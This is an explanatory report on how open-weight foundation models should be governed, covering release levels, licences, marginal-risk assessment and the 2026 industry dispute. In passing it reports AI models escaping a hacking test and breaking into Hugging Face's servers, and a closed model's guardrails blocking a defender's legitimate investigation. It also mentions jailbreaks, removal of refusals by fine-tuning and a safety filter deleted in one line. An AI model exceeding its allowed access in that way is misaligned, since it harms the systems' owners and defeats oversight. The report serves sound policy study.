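# Principles for Governing Open Foundation Models

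## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open foundation model is a large AI model that anyone can download, run and change. It is called a "foundation" model because developers train it on a great mass of text, images or other data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks, from translation to writing software. To publish such a model, a developer releases its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an interface. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss have open weights. *Open source ou open weights*, from the French technology site Clubic, cites a November 2026 catalogue of 648 language models, of which 310 had open weights and 241 were closed.

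### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To run a model, a user therefore needs its weights, its architecture (the plan of the layers) and a program that does the arithmetic. The user does not need to repeat the training, which is the expensive part.

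GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in August 2026, gives an idea of the scale. The model's record on the download site Hugging Face, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion parameters in 141 files. Nearly every parameter takes up one byte, so the files total about 756 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The model is harder to run than to store, and the cloud vendor Spheron recommends eight data-centre graphics processors with a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The model uses only about 39 billion parameters at each step, but the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

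Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it can teach the model a new language, a company's vocabulary or a different manner of responding. One method that takes little compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that this takes hours on a single high-end processor. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, needs only an ordinary interface and not the weights, so a competitor can copy some of the abilities of even a closed model.

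To guard against harmful use, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They also use filters, monitoring and account bans, which run on their own machines. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not these other safeguards.

### Degrees of release

There are several degrees of openness between a secret model and a fully open one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

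| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests and read the outputs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Query the model from their own programs, sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy, run and alter the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
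| Fully open | Obtain the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM |

Levels further down the table let outsiders audit and study more but give the developer less control. In a staged release, the developer moves through the levels over time. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and researched possible harms in the meantime. A leak can cut this process short. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

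Choosing who can use a model is separate from choosing whether to host it or offer it for download. A developer can vet applicants for a hosted model and later revoke their access. It can also vet applicants for a download, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles, where the developer cannot see them do it. Vetting still makes the weights harder to obtain. A developer that wants to give selected users access under conditions it can enforce (structured access) has to keep the weights private.

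The meaning of "open source" is also disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. An AI system qualifies as open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

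The definition does not require developers to supply the training data, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "terrible" for this reason. He argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data are a neural network's source code, because they are how the model gets its programming. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It argues that developers may lawfully train on some medical or copyrighted material that they may not pass on, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. That is true of fine-tuning, but it is a less convincing answer to Schneier when someone wants to find out where a model's errors came from.

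Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. The research models Pythia and OLMo passed, but Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not. BLOOM, which Solaiman counts as fully open, would probably have passed under a different licence. Solaiman ranks models by what outsiders can access, whereas the definition also covers what they may do with it.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework separates these two matters. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, names them completeness (which parts the developer has released) and openness (whether each part has an open licence). LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes:

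- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, "Open Science Model", adds the datasets and the parameters from intermediate stages of training.

Class I requires more on data than the Open Source Initiative does. Even Class III requires a licence that permits use of the parameters for any purpose.

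Despite these schemes, Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) found in November that there was still no single accepted definition of an "open" model. In the following chapters, "open model" means a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds.

### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The Italian firm noze examined the new licence and reports in *GLM-5.3* that it follows the MIT text almost word for word, expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative works, and adds one condition.

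*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduces the clause, which applies if the licensee or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds 10 billion US dollars over any 12 consecutive months. Such a licensee "must pass Z.AI's security review" before it uses the model, or anything derived from it, for a commercial purpose. Z.ai reasonably determines the scope and method of the review. As noze explains, "Model as a Service" means giving third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The term excludes both selling end-user products with the model built into particular features and merely relaying requests to models that someone else hosts.

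Very few companies meet these conditions, and for everyone else the licence works much like MIT. It is still not an open-source licence, because the first freedom in the Open Source Initiative's definition is use without having to ask permission, and some companies must pass the licensor's review. The weights would also fall short of Class III under the Linux Foundation's wording. Even a plain MIT licence would not have been enough for the Open Source Initiative, since the files on Hugging Face include no training code. Z.ai did release the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT.

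Brand and Lambert note that the licence does not define "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version. A start-up partly owned by a large cloud company therefore cannot tell from the English text whether it needs a review. They also describe a reversal during 2026, when Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, another standard permissive licence, while leading Chinese developers added restrictions. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires anyone who sells inference or fine-tuning to sign a commercial agreement.

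Courts may not fully enforce such terms. Software licences rest on copyright, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a file of weights is basically data and contains nothing that can be copyrighted. Even if the terms are enforceable, a licensor can only use a clause like Z.ai's against parties it can find and sue, which would include a global cloud company but not an anonymous user with rented processors.

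### Five properties of open models

The differences that matter for governance arise mostly because people can download the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and weaker monitoring. Each property creates both a benefit and a risk through the same mechanism.

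The most obvious change is broader access. Several kinds of research into how models work and how to secure them are impossible without weights, and publication opens that research to people outside the few companies that train large models. It also gives access to people the developer would have turned away. Meta intended its first LLaMA model for approved users, but by March 2023 the weights were effectively public. Users still need skill and hardware, though these barriers can fall quickly. About a week after GLM-5.3 was released, noze counted 74,544 downloads of one set of compressed versions, which need less memory than the original.

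When a model's weights are published, others can customise it through fine-tuning, which can bring both benefits and risks. They can improve the model in a language its developer neglected and decide for themselves what behaviour is acceptable in their setting, but they can also train it not to refuse requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed models have a similar weakness when the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, but in that case the developer chooses the methods and can withdraw the service.

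A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to an outside company. Some institutions could not use such a model otherwise. But the developer's safeguards around the model do not come with the weights, so the user decides whether to install a content filter.

The developer of a closed model can shut it down, and often does. AI Central reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Scientists also cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. When weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. According to noze, the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed 94,403 downloads by 2 September 2026, eight days after the model's release. Not every download is a separate lasting copy, but if Z.ai discovered a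 dangerous ability in the model and took the page down, existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

Some research depends on weaker monitoring, though it is the hardest of the five to see as a benefit. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the output. The risk is that the developer does not notice a fraud campaign or close the account behind it. How much oversight remains depends on where the model runs. There is practically none on a private computer. A general cloud provider rents out processors, and the developer does not see what customers run on them. Companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they serve, and a developer can arrange some monitoring with them. Z.ai's review clause is aimed at the largest of these companies.

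A developer cannot publish only some of these properties. A hospital and a fraudster download the same file, and a licence cannot stop the fraudster from misusing it. Attackers get past the safeguards of closed models too, so the relevant risk is what publication adds to what people can already do. But the developer loses most of its control once the weights are published. When, if ever, should publishing weights be limited? Should the developer decide, or the platforms that distribute and host models, or a government? And what evidence should they need, given that some of it will exist only after the model is released?

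## The principles that have been proposed

Since 2023, researchers, companies and advocacy groups have tried to answer these questions. Most of their answers rest on six principles, each of which would rule something out.

| Principle | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Openness has public value, so limits need a justification | Banning open weights as a category |
| Judge risk against a baseline | Restricting a model for giving help that people can already get elsewhere |
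| Test open and closed models alike | Exempting a capable model from tests because its weights are open |
| Take more care over irreversible steps | Publishing a highly capable model after only the checks that a hosted one would need |
| Put duties on whoever can carry them out | Making a developer answer for copies it can neither see nor change |
| Scale burdens to capability | Demanding the same tests of a university's small model as of the most powerful ones |

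### The value of openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" for safety and security. More than 1,800 people have signed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny has repeatedly made technology safer. They also rejected the idea that tight corporate control is the only protection against large-scale harm. They had different views about releasing models, and did not claim that developers should publish every one. They declared strong agreement only that open, responsible and transparent approaches will be critical to safety.

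Restrictions on open models also carry risks. In the Stanford University policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that closed models may concentrate power in their developers' hands, and that many products could come to depend on the same model. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" in regulating the publication of open models. In November 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that government restrictions were currently a greater risk than the security problems of open models.

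Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness is valuable but question how much of its value depends on publishing weights. They divide the "democratisation" of AI into four parts: who develops it, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. Publishing weights helps most with development, although few outsiders can afford to train a leading model and the original developer can absorb the improvements that others make. It helps least with governance, because the public gains little say over what companies build. People can also sometimes benefit from a model without having it. For example, if a drug-discovery system might also design poisons, a few authorised users could run it and the medicines could be made available to everyone.

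On this view, limiting publication is easier to justify where vetted access, outside audits or public oversight would provide the same benefits. Seger and colleagues concede that these substitutes are imperfect. For instance, auditors without full access will find it harder to spot faults.

### Risk against a baseline

Bommasani and colleagues argue that limits on open models should be justified by marginal risk, the risk that these models add to that of closed models or of older technology such as search engines. They consider it insufficient to show that a model is dangerous. In 2023, for example, some studies warned that language models could give out dangerous information about biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues replied that the same information was on Wikipedia, and that an attacker would still need laboratory experience and equipment. Their reply concerned the models of 2023,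 and a more capable model could add more risk.

In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) applied the comparison to benefits as well, writing that release decisions "should depend on the assessment of marginal risks and marginal benefits". The paper came out of a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held in Italy. The 18 authors had previously argued for quite different policies. They included Elizabeth Seger, who had led the paper on withholding some highly capable models, and Deborah Raji and Aviya Skowron, who had signed Mozilla's statement.

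The group agreed that open models were a positive and lasting part of AI, and that a small number of models, mostly future ones, might need a more restrictive release. They did not settle which baseline to use when measuring a model's added risk. That choice can decide the outcome, because the same model may add little risk compared with the best closed model but a great deal compared with a search engine.

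### Equal tests and irreversible steps

Comparing the risks of open and closed models requires evidence about both. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against a "two-tier system" of rigorous scrutiny for closed models and minimal oversight for open ones with similar abilities. In their example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open model R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure the risks Anthropic tested for, so the example is better evidence that scrutiny is uneven than that the two models are equally dangerous.

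Other proposals set stricter requirements for open models than for closed ones, because developers can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Seger and colleagues add that a developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and that people who want the model's dangerous abilities have a reason to keep the old version.

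Seger and colleagues conclude that a developer that intends to publish a model's weights should assess the risks more thoroughly than it otherwise would, and should also assess what others could turn the model into. The outside experts who probe a model for dangerous behaviour therefore need to be able to fine-tune it before release. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code, so for later versions Stability AI took inappropriate content out of the training data instead.

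Bateman and colleagues use the term "precautionary friction" for steps that slow a release, such as staged release and structured access. They recommend it in many cases for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Neither they nor Seger and colleagues would necessarily keep a model closed permanently. Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to publish as society builds better defences.

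### Who carries the duties, and how heavy they are

Once the weights are public, the developer is only one of several parties who can prevent harm. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps these parties. It followed a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, held with the software platform GitHub. One of its examples is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. A developer can keep harmful images out of the training data, and someone who adapts the model can add a content filter. A hosting platform can enforce rules against models tailored to make such images. An app maker can detect the images and let users report them, and a social network can limit their spread.

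In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who created the web publishing software Drupal, turns this division of labour into the rule that "responsibility should follow control." He compares it to road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. Under his rule, a model's developer would answer for testing it and deciding to release it, and the platform that distributes the files would answer for their origin and integrity. A company that builds a product would answer for what the product is permitted to do, and the user would answer for deliberate misuse.

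The AI Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles* are vaguer. They make safety the responsibility of "everyone in the AI supply chain" without assigning tasks, so each party can claim that safety is someone else's job. Srikumar and colleagues warn that in a long chain, some responsibilities can end up with no one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose.

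Bateman and colleagues want evaluation and monitoring to be "proportional to the model's apparent capability and potential impact". Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but applying the same rules to all ten would make little sense.

The AI Alliance also appeals to proportionality when it objects to "disproportionate regulatory burdens" on open innovation. But Bateman and colleagues would reduce the burden on weak models, whether open or closed, while the AI Alliance's wording protects openness itself and sets no upper limit on capability.

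### The dispute of July 2026

These principles became the subject of a public dispute in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*), and US officials were said to be considering limits on Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

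OpenAI and Google signed within days, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, and Buytaert says there were eventually more than 230 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July.

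| Issue | Industry letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Access, competition and customers' control | Open weights improve all three | Agrees, but on competition only for some uses |
| Control after release | The developer loses it, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult |
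| Distillation | A legitimate technique; targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying | Accepts targeted measures and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Safeguards | Outside researchers can find flaws and develop protections | Open weights do not necessarily make this easier |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | Broad access may well help attackers more |
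| What governments should do | Avoid "premature restrictions" and widen access to computing power | Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and keep powerful chips from China |

Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on. Amodei told his critics that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

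Amodei rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, but the signatories claimed less than that. They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to them. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, but unless vetted access would leave out too many defenders, it is a weaker argument for publishing the weights, which gives attackers the same models.

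An incident that same month suggests it might. Several of OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, whose safety guardrails blocked the work, and then switched to the open model GLM-5.2. A closed model's refusals can obstruct a defender, but the incident doesn't measure how much attackers gain from the same open model. The developer of a closed model could also relax its guardrails for security teams it has vetted.

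Amodei fears, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

The letter's argument about cyberattacks and Amodei's about viruses could both be right. Seger and colleagues adopt factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Publication favours defenders if attackers would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway, if many people can help to find a remedy, and if the remedy works and can be distributed cheaply. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, because a patch usually fixes the flaw completely and automatic updates deliver it. A vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed. Flaws in AI models are also harder to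 fix than those in ordinary software, which weakens the letter's comparison with open-source code.

Amodei wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but who benefits also depends on how quickly defenders can act, which no test of the model can measure. Anthropic has also not always waited for test results before judging open models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, recently said that open models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see.

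The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They do not mention mandatory tests, which Senator Mark Warner had called for the week before and Amodei would make a condition of release. Protections tied to demonstrated harms would come too late if a model's first such harm were a catastrophe. Mandatory tests would impose needless costs if no such harm is likely, and large companies could bear those costs more easily than small ones. Amodei would therefore exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

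### Where the principles collide

*Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) points out that a policy that never mentions open models can still burden their developers much more than developers of closed models. Suppose a law requires all developers to monitor how people use their models and to withdraw any model that causes serious harm. The developer of a closed model can do both, but, as Kapoor and colleagues observed, the developer of an open model can do neither for copies on other people's machines, and can comply only by not publishing the model.

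Two proposals from 2023 would have had a similar effect. One was to make developers liable for what people do with their models, including modified versions. The other was to require watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text as machine-made, but fine-tuning removed the watermarks of the time. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post about the Stanford brief, called the combination "a de facto ban" on open models.

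Supporters of such duties reply that if a model is safe only while someone monitors it, a model that nobody can monitor is less safe, so the unequal burden reflects a real difference. Buytaert's rule removes part of the conflict by moving the duty to someone who can perform it. Srikumar and colleagues note that a service that hosts models for customers may be able to monitor their use, as an application's developer can. On a private computer, however, only the user can carry out the duty, and a criminal will not. Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, the decision to publish it could be the last point at which anyone had real control. His rule would then imply that the developer must keep the weights private.

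Whether equal testing conflicts with stricter limits for open release depends on what "equal" means. Suppose a closed model and an open model are equally able to plan a cyberattack, and both refuse to do so. The closed model might pass a safety review because its developer can filter requests and ban accounts, while the open one might fail because users can train the refusals away. To allow the same remaining risk from both, regulators have to set a lower capability limit for open models. If they use the same limit for both, they either accept more risk from the open model or hold back the closed one unnecessarily.

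The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers of open models run the established tests and add others for what happens after fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues would grant openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", which means similar scrutiny with unequal results. Amodei asks for tests of both open and closed models but does not say whether both should meet the same standard.

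Placing heavier burdens on more capable models can miss harm that is already happening. The best-documented harms in the 2023 brief by Bommasani and colleagues were sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. People made these images with generators that take far less computing power to train than large language models, so a licence requirement for the largest models would not have covered those generators. Bateman and colleagues describe small models built to do harm as a known but neglected problem. Rules for the platforms that share such models or images would address this problem better than a capability threshold.

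Judging each release against a baseline is also in tension with taking care over irreversible steps. Every open release adds to what people can already get, which raises the baseline for the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

The proposals disagree most over the burden of proof. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. When evidence is limited, a model would therefore be released under Buytaert's test but restricted under theirs. The evidence often is limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*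 (2026) lists both the added risk of open models and the effectiveness of their safeguards as unknown.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes an advance agreement on when developers release model weights. Leading US laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would commit to publishing the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. After a model passed, its developer could no longer keep it closed merely because that was more profitable. The evaluators would still have to decide how much risk an open model may carry, and whether a closed model may carry more.

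## Marginal risk as a test for restricting open models

Anyone deciding whether to allow a model's publication needs to know its marginal risk, meaning how much risk publication would add. A US government review adopted this test in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing it, borrowed from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and what defenses already exist.

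### The six steps

The analyst considers one kind of misuse at a time, such as spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends someone an email tailored to them.

1. Name the threat. The analyst describes the misuse and how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is, because a lone fraudster and a state agency have different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails before language models existed, and some of them succeeded.
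3. List the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against fraud).
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If a filter catches fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them, the model adds little. It adds more if it makes a new kind of attack possible or produces more material than the defenders can handle.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defences change in response to attacks, and open models can themselves help, for example in detecting disinformation.
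6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The comparison in step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3. An experiment can show that a model writes persuasive fraudulent emails without showing that more people will lose money, since the emails still have to get past the filter.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and reached opposite results. In one, an attacker uses an open model to search software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and they have a natural advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to cover them all. But companies use several layers of defence, pay outsiders to report flaws, and can run the same search tools first.

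Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. They also doubted that monitoring a closed model would help much, because honest programmers ask models to find flaws too. When they showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2, both identified the problem. Google was already using language models to test software and explain malicious files. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

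That conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption looks weaker now. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists two closed models from April 2026 among those with the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing. AISI regards the time before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare, but only defenders with access to the best closed systems can use it. The 2024 conclusion therefore needs to be reassessed for today's models.

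The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and later with face-swapping programs. Open image generators made this easier, because a user could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill. Developers of closed generators could enforce rules against such images, but users of open generators easily got around such rules. There had already been victims, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

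Kapoor and colleagues still did not recommend restricting open image generators. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and so many copies exist that they thought it infeasible to stop the spread. They favoured action against models tailored to make such images and against the distribution of the images themselves. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* identifies one place to act, the model-sharing site CivitAI, which had let users offer rewards for the best model for making pornography of a real person. A high marginal risk is a reason to act, but restricting the model may not work.

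### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked whether it covered the six steps.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
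| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Intimate images without consent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the studies described a threat clearly, but four of the seven gave no evidence of added risk. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not examine the cost of distributing propaganda, which includes running fake accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing, in which case cheaper text would change little.

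The biological weapons study did not compare the model's help with what a person could find online. Two other studies, published in January 2024 by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI, did. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both studies found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need. Both tested the models of that time, so their results are weak evidence about later models.

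Only the study of child sexual abuse images was complete. It showed that computer-generated images had been rare on the forums where offenders share such material, and described how platforms and the law dealt with them. It also found that most of the generated images came from versions of the open model Stable Diffusion, and discussed the weaknesses of each possible countermeasure.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, though it cannot show by itself that open models add risk. Their own review is limited because it covers only one study per harm and did not require the studies to compare open models with anything. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but they gave reasons for every score, which readers can check. The review shows that evidence was scarce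 in early 2024, but it does not establish that the risk was low.

### How the baseline changes the answer

An open model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at some harm, and 10 succeed with existing tools, 12 with a closed model that has its safeguards on, and 15 with an open model. Suppose also that the closed model is as capable as the open one, so that criminals who got past its safeguards would succeed 15 times.

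| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Added by the open model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Closed model with safeguards | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Closed model, safeguards bypassed | 15 | 0 | 0% |

All three rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The first row compares the open model with a world without such AI. The second compares it with a world where criminals can already use the closed model, which accounts for two of the five extra successes. A regulator that allowed increases of up to 30% would restrict the open model under the first comparison but permit it under the second.

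The table also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If more people tried because nobody monitored the model, and they made 2,000 attempts, 30 would succeed. That is three times the original number, although the success rate rose by only half. The percentages also do not show how much harm each success causes. Five more stolen passwords and five more epidemics would both count as a 50% increase.

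Publishing an open model can also change the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly. Suppose this raised the closed model's figure from 12 to 14. A later comparison would attribute only one extra success to the open model, because it would miss the damage that publication had done to the closed model's safeguards. The closed model's developer could repair those safeguards and bring the figure back down, but nobody could do the same for every copy of the open model.

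### With or without safeguards

OpenAI had to choose a baseline in 2025, when it assessed its open model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company compared gpt-oss with three open models and with a "helpful-only" version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI used this version to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of o3, either by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. On biology tests by the outside group SecureBio, gpt-oss performed about as well as the helpful-only o3 and better than DeepSeek's R1. By this measure, the release added little beyond what o3 could do without safeguards, though presumably more beyond what it does for customers. It also added something to what people could already download.

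A baseline that ignores a closed model's safeguards favours publication, because it assumes that attackers can already get everything the closed model can provide. If the safeguards work, this baseline understates the open model's marginal risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Other closed models have safeguards that are easier to bypass, and the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5.

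The most informative baseline is therefore a closed model with its safeguards on, after testers have realistically tried to defeat them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and want analysts to examine how well its protections work. The open model should be tested just as rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends judging it by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse but tested the rival open models as released, which would, if anything, have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

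Comparing capabilities alone can lead to the wrong conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest leading models at hacking tasks. A Semafor columnist argued that the model posed no risk to national security, partly because it was similarly weak at finding security flaws. But a strong closed model belongs in the baseline only if attackers can get it to help them. If they can't, a weaker open model may still be the best one available to them.

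### Who has to prove what

The six steps do not settle whether to restrict open models when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues think governments should consider further measures only after research has reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant. The blog post on their earlier policy brief recommends investing in early warning signs, but urges caution about policies that would sacrifice the benefits of open models without reducing harm. On that view, the six incomplete studies are a reason not to restrict open models, whereas Özcan and colleagues, who want safety demonstrated first, would treat them as a reason to ask developers for better evidence.

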